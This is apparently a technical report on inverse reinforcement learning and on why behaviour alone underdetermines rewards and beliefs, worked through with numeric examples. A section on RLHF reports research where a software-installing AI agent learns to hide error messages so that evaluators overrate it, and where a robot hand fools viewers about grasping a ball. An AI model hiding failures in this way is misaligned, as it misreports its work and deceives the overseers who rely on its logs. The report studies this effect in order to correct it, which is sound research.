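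Evidence about how a mind works could also restrict the planner, because the theorem is only about behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player who has a very strong hand and whose opponent, Bob, is betting confidently. She calls, which makes them compare hands, instead of folding and letting him have the money. She may want to win and judge from her cards that she will, or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and judge from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are opposites in this hand. But if we could read the procedure in her head, we would see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are good or when they are poor.

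This works only if we can tell which part of the procedure stands for the cards and which for Bob. *Anchoring vs Taste* applies the same idea to chocolate, modelling an agent as parts that pass information to one another. If information about taste is passed on, while the anchor affects the assessment but isn't passed on, taste looks like a preference and anchoring like a bias. The essay also describes a second agent that behaves identically but has different internal connections, so that anchoring is the preference and a liking for nuts is the bias. Evidence about minds can therefore separate explanations that behaviour can't, once we accept a rule about which internal structures count as preferences. That rule is again an assumption, but it is far more specific and defensible than a prior over all possible planners.

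A few such assumptions may be enough. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers giving a learning system a few labelled examples, such as "this is anchoring, and it is a bias". In his optimistic scenario, the examples teach the system what psychologists mean by a bias, and it can then learn the rest from their books. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. The system then treats the books as more behaviour to predict, and it miscategorises cases that the labels don't cover. He doesn't say which scenario is more likely. A commenter, Sammy Martin, suggests also using what people approve of, since they often disapprove of what they do out of bias.

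A more modest approach is to make an assumption about the planner that could be true of many people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes that the person is still learning and will improve with practice, in one version by approaching a softmax policy over time. Even with this assumption, the paper guarantees in only some settings that an observer will learn the reward, and it proves that no such guarantee is possible in others.

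## What a wrong explanation costs

People infer an agent's utilities to predict what it will do if nothing changes, to predict what it will do after a change, or to act on its behalf. Observationally equivalent explanations, by definition, predict the same behaviour in the environment that produced the data. An observer who picks the wrong one will therefore predict behaviour in that environment just as well, but may make serious errors in the other two tasks.

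The study of Danish car owners involved both of the harder tasks. Rawat and Rust report that its economists concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could raise revenue, reduce carbon emissions and make most Danes better off. The results on revenue and emissions depend on predicting what drivers would do under different taxes. The result on welfare also depends on what drivers want. If the taxes had varied more in the past, a statistical summary of behaviour might have predicted the response without estimating utilities, but it couldn't have shown who would be better off.

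### The patient reads the trial results

The patient who takes her medicine on four days out of five shows how large the disagreement can be. Her reward is 10 for recovery and −1.61 for a day without the medicine. Two explanations fit her behaviour. If she is hopeful, she believes that a dose works with probability 0.9, and her reward for taking it is −8.32. If she is sceptical, she believes that the probability is 0.1, and her reward for taking it is −1.12.

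Now she reads a trial report that puts the probability at 0.1. If she is sceptical, she learns nothing new and goes on taking the medicine 80% of the time. If she is hopeful, she has to plan again. Let V be the value of being ill, which was 0 under her old belief. With σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, her new plan satisfies

Q(take) = −8.32 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9V) = −7.42 + 0.81V

Q(skip) = −1.61 + 0.9V

V = ln(exp(Q(take)) + exp(Q(skip)))

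The solution is V = −15.97, which gives Q(take) = −20.36 and Q(skip) = −15.98. The gap is 4.38, so the odds of taking the medicine are exp(−4.38), or 0.0126, and she takes it on about 1.2% of days.

Her doctor may also want to know what is best for her. The last two rows of this table give the discounted sum of her rewards under two fixed plans, using the true probability of 0.1:

| | If she is hopeful | If she is sceptical |
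|---|---|---|
| Takes the medicine before reading the report | 80% | 80% |
| Takes the medicine after reading the report | 1.2% | 80% |
| Value of taking it every day until it works | −39.1 | −1.2 |
| Value of never taking it | −16.1 | −16.1 |

A doctor who persuades the hopeful patient to take the medicine every day lowers her utility by 23 units, and one who stops prescribing it to the sceptical patient lowers hers by 15. Averaging over the two explanations doesn't help much. A doctor who thinks them equally likely will predict that she takes the medicine on 41% of days after the news, which is wrong under both explanations. Never taking the medicine has a higher expected value than taking it every day if the probability that she is hopeful exceeds 39%. No record of her doses before the news can change that probability, so the choice of treatment depends on the doctor's prior.

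### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

Some predictions are the same under every explanation that fits. Take the case where the observer knows the agent's beliefs, temperature and discount factor, so that reward shaping is the only remaining ambiguity. A prediction about a changed environment is then safe if the change turns every shaping term into another shaping term, because shaping terms don't affect the policy. This sorts the common kinds of change:

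| Change | Do all the fitting rewards give the same prediction? |
|---|---|
| A payment of known worth for some action | Yes, since the shaping terms stay as they were |
| An existing option disappears | Yes, since the shaping terms for the other options stay as they were |
| All rewards double | Yes, since twice a shaping term is a shaping term |
| Actions lead to different places | Not in general |
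| The agent becomes more or less patient | Not in general |
| A new option appears | No, unless its reward is known |

The woman who divides her time between home and the gym illustrates the first row. Three sets of rewards fitted her behaviour but gave different predictions of what she would do if the gym closed. Suppose instead that it stays open and her employer gives her a bonus worth 1 each time she goes there. All three sets now predict that she will set out from home 35% of the time instead of 20%. They also predict that she will stay at the gym 17% of the time instead of 20%, because she has to go home before she can earn the bonus again.

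If her beliefs are also unknown, even this kind of prediction can fail. If we pay the patient a bonus worth 1 for each dose and tell her nothing about the medicine, the sceptical patient will take it 88% of the time. The hopeful patient will take it only 82% of the time, because she expects each dose to cure her and so end the payments. The two predictions differ much less than they do after the trial report, and both are for an increase.

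A wrong explanation can do the most harm when the environment changes where actions lead. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) allow the reward to depend on the next state as well as on the action. They prove that two rewards that fit the same policy in the old environment can then be about as different as rewards can be in the new one, however small the change in transition probabilities.

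For example, an action succeeds or fails with equal probability, and the agent behaves as if its average reward were 0. Success might be worth 10 and failure −10, or the other way round. If the chance of success rises to 0.51, the average becomes 0.2 in the first case and −0.2 in the second. If the rewards are 1,000 and −1,000, the average becomes 20 or −20, and nothing in the agent's behaviour limits how large the rewards can be. An observer who could use other knowledge to rule out rewards outside the range −10 to 10 would limit the error to 0.2. The theorem is a reason to look for such knowledge, but it doesn't show that every small change makes predictions worthless.

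### Ruling out a decision

An observer who can't predict what an agent will do may still be able to rule out some decisions. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

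Their medical AI, which chooses between two treatments, was not even weakly predictable for patients on a second drug that makes everyone's blood pressure good. In the original environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 works for half of them. The AI knows this, but the observer doesn't know what it expects for the other 60% once the drug has changed their blood pressure. In the worst case for treatment 1, the AI expects treatment 1 to fail for all of that 60% and treatment 0 to work for all of them. Its estimated success rates would then be 40% for treatment 1 and 20% + 60% = 80% for treatment 0, so the lower limit on the difference (treatment 1 minus treatment 0) is −40 percentage points.

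Now let a share s of the original patients have good blood pressure, with the treatments working as before for them. The same worst case gives s for treatment 1 and s/2 + (1 − s) for treatment 0, so treatment 1 does better even in the worst case if s is above two thirds. If s is 90%, the AI must expect treatment 1 to do at least 35 percentage points better, so an observer can be sure it won't choose treatment 0.

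This guarantee assumes that the observer knows what the AI wants and that the AI's beliefs about the original patients are true. Bellot and colleagues also show that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI thinks its own decisions are fair or harmful.

### When a wrong agent model does no harm

Every agent model simplifies, so the true explanation is usually not among those the observer considers, though it has been so far in this report. Skalse and Abate ask which simplifications still lead to a useful reward. In their analysis, the behaviour comes from one agent model, but the analyst infers the reward by inverting another. Their weaker standard of success requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

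By the weaker standard, a lot of misspecification is harmless. If the analyst assumes softmax noise over ordinary values, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as, in every state, the agent sometimes takes each action and takes the best one most often. How it distributes its errors over the other actions doesn't matter. If an agent model breaks either condition, the analyst will get the optimal policies wrong for at least one possible reward.

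Many of the agents described so far break this rule. The hopeful patient takes her medicine on most days although she would be better off never taking it, so an analyst who assumes that her beliefs are true will conclude that she should take it. An agent that foresees its own noise can also break the rule. At σ = 1, it values a hall with two rooms worth 1 each at 1.69, so it usually prefers the hall to a single room worth 1.5.

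By the stronger standard, Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong temperature is the only harmless error in both of the usual softmax models, the one with noise over ordinary values and the one with anticipated noise. A wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds even if the temperature depends on the reward, so that the agent is more careful when it cares more.

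The assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no error, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate consider the version in which the policy includes every optimal action in each state. Two rewards then produce the same behaviour exactly when they have the same optimal policies. If an agent with one reward deviates from this model but behaves as the model predicts for a second reward, the analyst will infer the second reward, which has different optimal policies.

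These tests are strict because an agent model fails if it leads to a wrong answer for even one reward function, however peculiar. An analyst who knows something about what people want may do better than the theorems guarantee.

### Small errors and large stakes

Skalse and Abate show that a nearly correct agent model does not guarantee a nearly correct reward if the model's error is in the transition probabilities or the discount factor. Failing to model an agent's false belief is an error in the transition probabilities.

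Suppose the patient believes that a treatment works with probability 0.90, but the true probability is 0.88. If recovery is worth 10, an analyst who assumes that she knows the true probability will misestimate her reward for taking the treatment by 0.9 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.18, which is too little to affect any advice.

But let the illness be grave and the treatment brutal, so that recovery is worth 1,000. To explain why she accepts treatment 80% of the time, her reward for it must be −810.2. The analyst will report −792.2, an error of 18. This changes the advice:

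| | Analyst's estimate | Her actual rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for one treatment | −792.2 | −810.2 |
| Value of repeating it until it works | −0.2 | −20.4 |
| Value of refusing it | −16.1 | −16.1 |
| Better plan | Treatment | Refusal |

The error in her reward is only about 2%, but it exceeds the difference between the plans because a huge loss almost cancels a huge benefit. Decisions about surgery, war or emigration may often have this form, unlike choices between cafés.

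A wrong discount factor does damage in a similar way. At γ = 0.9, the gym's imaginary deposit of 9 on entry, returned as 10 one step later, had a net value of zero. An agent with γ = 0.95 would gain 0.5 from it, or 500 if the deposit and its return were a thousand times as large. Skalse and Abate find this result surprising because people who work on reinforcement learning usually choose γ somewhat arbitrarily.

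They also consider small errors of any kind in the policy, whether from a slight bias or from estimating it with too few observations. An agent model is safe against these errors only if very different rewards always lead to clearly different policies. No continuous agent model has this property, including both softmax models. For example, a person who very slightly prefers tea to coffee may choose tea 50.1% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference may choose tea 49.9% of the time. An unmodelled bias of 0.2 percentage points could make either person look like the other.

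Skalse and Abate point out that their proof uses only rewards very close to zero, and that real agents probably don't have such rewards. Inferring the reverse of such a weak preference also does little harm. But "close to zero" means small relative to the noise. A choice frequency of 50.1% corresponds to a utility gap of 0.004σ, which could still matter if σ is large.

### When a bias is informative

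Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) with many biases from psychology. A wrong model of the bias could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. A biased person is not necessarily harder to understand than a rational one, because a correctly modelled bias can reveal things that perfect planning would not.

In the earlier corridor of seven cells, an optimal agent with γ = 0.9 walked to cell 7, worth 1 per step, for any worth v of cell 3 between −6.561 and 0.729. A short-sighted agent with γ = 0.5 walks on from cell 3 only if v is below 0.5³ = 0.125, and crosses cell 3 from cell 2 only if v is above −0.125.

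| Worth of cell 3 (v) | Patient agent (γ = 0.9) | Short-sighted agent (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | Walks to cell 7 | Refuses to cross cell 3 |
| 0 | Walks to cell 7 | Walks to cell 7 |
| 0.5 | Walks to cell 7 | Settles in cell 3 when it gets there |

The short-sighted agent does worse, but its behaviour reveals more about how much it values cell 3, because the distant prize no longer outweighs that value. This only helps an observer who knows the agent is short-sighted. If the agent settles in cell 3 when v is 0.5, an observer who assumes γ = 0.9 will wrongly conclude that v is at least 0.729.

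The advantage is limited, because as γ approaches zero, the agent's choices show only whether it likes or dislikes cell 3, not how much.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators compare AI outputs and choose based on what they believe happened, so their false beliefs affect the inferred reward just as the patient's did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses evaluators who see only part of what happened.

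Let a history h be everything that happened in one attempt at a task, and G(h) the sum of the evaluator's rewards over that history. She sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and gives each history a probability B(h|o). The table of these probabilities is the belief matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each history. To her, an observation is worth

(BG)(o) = Σ B(h|o) G(h)

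Under softmax choice, the log odds that she prefers o to o′ are ((BG)(o) − (BG)(o′))/σ. Her feedback therefore depends on G only through BG.

Now add to G any function K of the history for which BK = 0, which means that K averages zero under her beliefs for every observation. The set of all such functions is the kernel of B. Since

B(G + K) = BG + BK = BG

an evaluator whose values were G + K would give exactly the same feedback as one whose values were G. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the learning system knows B and σ, this is the only ambiguity in G apart from an added constant, which doesn't affect any choice. They count only those K that are themselves sums of rewards for the states visited, because G has that form.

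Their main example is an AI agent that installs software. It first installs a graphics driver and then either stops or tries to install a second program, CUDA. It can use a command that hides error messages. The evaluator reads the log afterwards. With one choice of numbers, and leaving out histories in which the driver was never installed, her beliefs and values are:

| | Stopped after the driver | Failed, error hidden | Failed, error shown | Succeeded, hiding off | Succeeded, hiding on |
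|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief if the log shows only the driver | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief if the log shows an error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief if the log shows success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Her values, G | 1 | −5 | −4 | 11 | 11 |
| An element of the kernel, K | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| G + K | 1 | −5 | −4 | 9 | 13 |

A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors. Her feedback therefore determines only the average value of the two kinds of success, which is 11 under both G and G + K. The two values of K could also be −2,000 and 2,000, and the average would still be 11.

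### Why the agent learns to hide its errors

Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees everything. With observations like these, it learns to value a history by how good its log looks, and a log that shows only the driver looks like (1 − 5)/2 = −2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's options compare as follows:

| What the agent does after installing the driver | Value under G | Value as it looks to the evaluator | Value under G + K |
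|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |

An agent that shows its errors would serve the evaluator best, but standard RLHF trains the agent to hide them, because she rates it higher when she doesn't know about a failure. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for behaviour that makes the evaluator overestimate the agent and therefore scores better in training. In this example, she overestimates it by 1.5 on average, and the agent need not intend to deceive anyone.

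More suspicion would remove this incentive. If she thought that a log showing only the driver meant a hidden failure with a probability above 5/6, it would look worse to her than an open error, and the agent would do better to show its errors. But suspicion can also lead the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it is hiding nothing. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver, and she suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.9. She then values stopping at −4.4 and openly trying CUDA at −2.5, which is its true value, so the agent learns to try CUDA. Lang and colleagues use the term overjustification for behaviour that gives the evaluator a more accurate picture but sacrifices too much reward to do so.

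They prove that the policy RLHF favours must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if each history produces a definite observation, the favoured policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy looks worse to the evaluator.

One remedy is to give the learning system the belief matrix, so that it interprets her feedback as a judgement of what she thinks happened. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four settings. Standard RLHF failed to find the optimal policy in all four, and the version with the belief matrix found it in three. In one of those three, the feedback was still ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attributed the result to luck.

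The failure came in the setting where CUDA installs half the time and she gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.5. As the last column of the table shows, this can happen because a system that knows exactly what she believes may still infer G + K, under which hiding errors is the best policy. Correcting for her beliefs removes the bias in favour of good-looking logs, but her feedback contains no information about the difference between histories she can't tell apart.

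### Modelling what evaluators believe

Nobody knows an evaluator's belief matrix exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, when the kernel leaves no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the matrix causes at most a proportional error in the inferred G. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's pessimistic results, because the error in G that the bound allows also grows with the size of G. For the patient facing the brutal treatment, an error of only 2% in one reward reversed the advice.

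The guarantee is also weak when the evaluator can barely tell two histories apart. Suppose she is 51% confident of history 1 and 49% confident of history 2 after seeing one log, and the reverse after seeing another. Her values for the two logs then differ by only 2% of the difference between her values for the histories, so the system has to multiply the difference it observes by 50. If it wrongly assumes 52% and 48%, it will multiply by 25 and infer half the true difference. If it swaps the two logs, an error of two percentage points in each probability, it will infer the opposite preference.

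A more basic problem is that people don't assign probabilities to entire histories. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes an evaluator's beliefs by features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball. Each history has some amount of each feature, and G is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the evaluator's weight for that feature. Her feedback is the same weighted sum, but with the amounts she believes are present.

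In an early RLHF experiment, for example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the learning system accounts for their belief that the ball was in the hand, it can attribute their approval to grasping and train the robot to grasp the ball despite their mistake.

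Too little variety in the evaluator's beliefs does harm. Suppose someone judges computer code by two features, whether it is correct and whether it passes its tests, and always assumes that the two go together. She believes the amounts of the two features are (1, 1) for code that passes and (0, 0) for code that fails, so her feedback reveals only the sum of her two weights. She would give the same feedback whether her weights were 10 for correctness and 0 for passing or the reverse, and a system that infers the reverse will accept incorrect code that passes its tests.

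Lang and Forré prove that G is fully determined if the believed feature amounts span the true ones, meaning that the features of every possible history are a weighted sum of the features she believes in for the various observations. In this example, a single program that she believes to be correct although it fails a test, (1, 0), would be enough, even if her belief is false.

This theorem still assumes that the system knows which features she uses. Lang and Forré therefore relax this assumption by allowing a broader model, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and is itself free of ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain the concepts people use, but they call the proposal preliminary and haven't tested it. Adding features makes a model more likely to include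 the evaluator's own, but it also makes ambiguity harder to rule out, because each feature adds another weight to infer from her feedback.

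## Which data and assumptions separate the explanations

One unusual program was enough to distinguish the weight an evaluator gives to correct code from the weight she gives to passing tests. In the restaurant example, data from two new kinds of evening are enough to separate utility, belief and noise.

### The restaurant example, solved

On ordinary evenings the woman goes to the restaurant 80% of the time, from which the observer can infer only that (qu − 1)/σ is 1.386. The observer also records her choices on two other kinds of evening. On the restaurant's weekly closing day, she chooses between the café, worth 1, and staying at home, worth 0, and she picks the café 73.1% of the time. When the restaurant has announced that it is open, she chooses it over the café 88.1% of the time.

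1. The choice between the café and home doesn't involve the restaurant, so its log odds are 1/σ. Since ln(0.731/0.269) = 1, σ is 1.
2. With σ = 1, the 80% on ordinary evenings gives qu = 1 + 1.386 = 2.386.
3. On announced evenings she has no doubt that the restaurant is open, so u − 1 = ln(0.881/0.119) = 2. Hence u = 3, and q = 2.386/3 = 0.795.

The three explanations in the original table agreed about ordinary evenings, but they disagree about the new ones:

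| Explanation | Café over staying at home | Restaurant over café when it is known to be open |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, q = 0.8, u = 2.98 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| σ = 1, q = 0.4, u = 5.97 | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| σ = 0.5, q = 0.8, u = 2.12 | 88.1% | 90.3% |

The first explanation was almost right. But the solution depends on several assumptions, and each of them could be false.

Her temperature must be the same in all three choices. If it rises to 1.5 on announced evenings, u is 4 and q is 0.60. If it falls to 0.5, u is 2 and q would have to be 1.19. That is impossible, so the observer would at least notice that something was wrong.

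The restaurant must also be worth the same to her on announced and ordinary evenings. If it makes announcements only when it has a special menu that adds 0.5 to her utility, an ordinary dinner there is worth 2.5 and q is 0.95.

She must believe the announcement. If she thinks such announcements are right nine times out of ten, then 0.9u = 3, so u is 3.33 and q is 0.72.

Finally, finding the restaurant closed must be no worse than staying at home. If the wasted walk costs her 0.5, q is 0.82.

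Three frequencies are just enough to determine three unknowns, so a test requires a fourth choice. With σ = 1 and u = 3, she should choose a restaurant she knows is open over staying at home 95.3% of the time. A different figure would suggest that her temperature varies. But the test can't detect the special menu or her doubts about the announcement, because in both cases going to the restaurant on an announced evening is still worth 3 to her.

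### The same rewards in two environments

The announcement changed what she knew. In a sequential problem, the observer can also learn from a change in what her actions lead to.

The woman who divides her time between home and the gym has σ = 1 and γ = 0.9. At home she sets out for the gym 20% of the time (log odds −1.39), and any value of being at the gym fits this behaviour. After the gym closes, setting out only brings her back home, and she does so 5% of the time (log odds −2.94).

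After the closure, setting out and staying lead to the same place, so −2.94 is the difference between their immediate rewards. The gap between −1.39 and −2.94, calculated from the unrounded figures, is 1.56. This is the discounted value to her of being at the gym rather than at home, and dividing it by 0.9 gives the undiscounted value, 1.73. With V = 0 at home and V = 1.73 at the gym, the inversion formula gives all four rewards: −0.22 for staying at home, −3.17 for going to the gym, −1.44 for staying there and 1.51 for going home.

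The general method writes the inversion formula once for each environment and equates the two results, because the reward is the same in both:

σ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = σ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

The equation holds for every state and action. The observer knows everything in it except V₁ and V₂, which enter linearly, so solving for them is ordinary algebra. The small world of 10 states and 4 actions gives 40 equations for 20 unknown values.

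Forty equations may still be too few if many of them are redundant. The number of independent equations, called the rank, can't exceed 19 here, because adding the same constant to every reward changes the values but neither policy. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank reaches this maximum, which is one less than twice the number of states. Cao and colleagues had already proved an equivalent result, but their condition is harder to check.

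The rank condition is easy to meet in randomly generated environments. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 examples with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the maximum, 35, in every one. The condition also held in a grid of 100 squares where the agent's moves went wrong with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other.

Comparing two agents who have the same rewards but different discount factors can identify those rewards in a single environment. Both agents give an action's immediate reward the same weight, but the more patient one gives its later consequences more weight, so the comparison separates the immediate reward from the value of what follows. Cao and colleagues tried this in a simulated world of 10 states and 5 actions. Given only the policy of an agent with a discount factor of 0.95, their program found the wrong rewards, though they reproduced the policy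 almost perfectly. When they added the policy of an agent with a discount factor of 0.25, the program recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

Such a pair is hard to find among real people, because two people who differ in patience probably differ in other ways too. The observer would also have to know both discount factors. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one agent through a changing environment instead. This is more realistic, but it requires the agent to keep the same tastes and adapt to each change.

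### What no number of environments can show

Some features of the world develop in the same way whatever the agent does. Rolland and colleagues call these exogenous variables and prove that if there is even one, the reward cannot be identified, however many environments are observed.

For example, suppose a woman gets an extra reward of −5 on every rainy day, whatever she does. She can't change the weather, so this part of her reward has no effect on her choices. Her choices can show that she dislikes walking in the rain, because she can stay in, but not how much she minds the rain itself.

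This doesn't matter for predicting what she will do in another rainy place, but it would matter if she were deciding whether to move to a drier country. Rolland and colleagues prove that behaviour in two environments is enough to predict behaviour in a third if and only if observing the agent in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a simulated windy grid, observing four agents under different wind patterns was enough to predict the best policy under other wind patterns, although the reward was still not identifiable.

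An assumption about the form of the reward can supply the missing part. Rolland and colleagues also simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. With 400 states, identifying the reward would have required a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's sales, remaining capital and investment, they could identify all three weights. This assumption is reasonable for a firm, whose accounts list these quantities, but nobody has such a list for a person.

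### Environments that are too similar

The rank condition either holds or fails, but estimates also depend on how much the environments differ. Suppose the gym stays open instead of closing, but the bus to it breaks down on 1% of trips and brings the woman back home. The rank condition still holds, but if being at the gym is worth 1.73 more than being at home, she will set out about 19.8% of the time instead of 20%.

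An observer who measures this frequency as 20.8% will conclude that being at the gym is worth about 7 less than being at home. If the observer made the same error of one percentage point after the gym closed, measuring 6% instead of 5%, the estimate would change only from 1.73 to 1.52.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case in which the observer infers a reward with the wrong sign. An agent receives a reward of 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. Its actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and very little effect in the other, so it acts almost at random in both. Although the rank condition holds, a reward of −1 in place of 1 fits the first policy perfectly and the second almost perfectly. This reward leads to a poor policy in a new environment where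 the agent's actions have more effect on the next state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose measuring the difference between environments by angles. The rewards that fit the policy in one environment differ only by reward shaping, so they form a flat sheet in the space of all rewards. A second environment gives another sheet, and the true reward lies where the two meet. If the sheets are nearly parallel, a small error in estimating either policy moves the meeting point a long way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the angle between two environments is large enough and the policy estimates are accurate enough, the recovered reward works well under any transition probabilities.

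Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that one environment is enough for small changes in the transition probabilities. They limit the size of the rewards, so their result is consistent with Skalse and Abate's warning about tiny changes.

The observer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities as well. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in these estimates can change the rank, so two environments may pass the test on the estimated probabilities but fail it on the true ones. They therefore require the environments to pass by a margin that grows with the estimation error.

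### Choosing environments actively

An observer who can choose where to watch an agent can learn more from some environments than from others. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing the environments. It suits settings such as a driving simulator, where changing the road conditions is easy but each demonstration takes up a skilled driver's time.

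The method first goes through all the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how strongly the best policy in each environment would respond to changes in the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It takes the next demonstration from the environment with the strongest response, and the cycle repeats.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the initial rounds, the largest error across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on the number of available environments. In environments outside this set, an additional error may remain however many demonstrations are collected, because none of the available environments reveals the relevant part of the reward.

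The tests used sets of 100 random mazes with three goals each. A variant that actively chose mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as a method that went through the mazes in turn did with 100. The proof doesn't cover this variant. It covers the version with initial rounds, which took about 60 demonstrations to catch up. Active choice brought no advantage when all the available environments revealed the same information.

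The active variant often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An agent in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that the squares it can reach are all worth the same to it. Someone collecting demonstrations by hand would probably have discarded these mazes as useless.

All the demonstrations came from simulated softmax agents with a known temperature. If the assumed temperature is wrong, Villin and colleagues' guarantees still hold, but with an extra error term.

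### When the agent doesn't know the environment

All of these results assume that the agent knows how each environment works. If it doesn't, a second environment can make the observer confident of a wrong answer.

Suppose the gym is shut on a few days a year without notice. The woman sets out on those days as often as on any other, 20% of the time. An observer who treats those days as a second environment, and assumes she knows the gym is shut, will find no difference in her behaviour and conclude that she values being at the gym as much as being at home. The calculation is correct, but she does not know the gym is shut when she decides whether to go, so from her point of view the environment has not changed.

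More environments don't help if the beliefs can vary freely between them. In the small world, each further environment adds 30 equations for the policy but 360 unknown belief probabilities.

With several environments, an observer can at least test the assumption that the agent's beliefs are true, which is impossible with one environment when rewards may depend on the action. In the small world, the 40 equations have a rank of at most 19, so at least 21 are left over as checks. An agent with false beliefs will usually violate some of these checks, and then no reward fits both policies. The observer will then know that an assumption is false but not which one, since a change in tastes or temperature could have the same effect. The gym example has no such checks, because the observer never sees the woman inside the closed gym.

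### An action of known reward

An observer with data from only one environment can use an action whose reward is known in every state, sometimes called an anchor. If a₀ is that action, the inversion formula becomes

V(s) − γE[V(s′)] = r(s,a₀) − σ log π(a₀|s)

where the average is over the states that follow a₀. Everything on the right is known. There is one equation and one unknown per state, and because γ is below 1 there is always exactly one solution. The other rewards follow from V.

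Economists often set the reward of one action, such as buying nothing, to zero in every state. This is an assumption about tastes, and it can be badly wrong. Suppose an analyst has only the data from before the gym closed and assumes that staying put is worth 0 both at home and at the gym. The formula then gives V = 2.23 at home and V = 16.09 at the gym, a difference of 13.9, when the true difference was 1.73.

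The error is so large because it accumulates. Her actual reward per step is 1.21 lower for staying at the gym than for staying at home, and with γ = 0.9 that difference adds up to 12.1. This analyst will predict that she sets out for a closed gym about one time in a million, when she actually does so 5% of the time.

A payment of known size is a better anchor than a convention if the observer knows what the money is worth to the agent. The best anchor is one that ends the process, such as an offer to leave an experiment with a fixed sum. Nothing follows it, so the term γE[V(s′)] disappears and the observer can calculate V without knowing what the agent believes.

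But even a perfect anchor doesn't separate beliefs from rewards for the other actions. The two explanations of the patient's behaviour already used the same values for being ill and being cured.

### Known rewards as evidence of beliefs

If the observer knows the rewards instead, behaviour is evidence of beliefs. The patient's reward for taking the medicine was −0.22 − 9b, where b is the chance she gives it of working. If her doctor uses a placebo, which she knows can't cure her, to learn that the reward for swallowing it is −5, then b is 0.53.

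This worked because the medicine has only two possible outcomes, full recovery or no change. With more possible outcomes, the observer learns only the value she expects on average. If a partial recovery worth 5 is also possible, an expected value of 5 could mean that she is certain of a partial recovery, or that she gives full recovery and no change a 50% chance each.

The reward is closer to being known in competitive sport than in most of life. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies whether top professionals serve to the receiver's left, right or body. A server has to mix these directions to remain unpredictable. In equilibrium, every serving strategy he uses must give him the same chance of winning the game, because otherwise he would do better to use the stronger ones more often.

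Anderson and colleagues tested this prediction on data from the Match Charting Project and rejected it. They then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a game, to calculate the best serving strategy against each opponent's actual behaviour. For most elite servers, that strategy gave a significantly higher chance of winning than the one they were using.

If a server wants only to win, but aims left 60% of the time although aiming right wins more points, he is either wrong about which serves work or failing to act on what he knows. If we assume softmax choice with winning as the reward, he must believe that aiming left is better by 0.405σ, where σ is the temperature. We then know the direction of his error, but its size depends on σ.

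The assumption that a player cares only about winning may also be false. He might enjoy long rallies, want to save energy for a later set or dislike double-faulting on television. Each of these preferences would make a well-informed player look mistaken. Assuming a single known goal is still far more plausible in professional tennis than in a choice of restaurant, because a lot of money is at stake and the rules define success.

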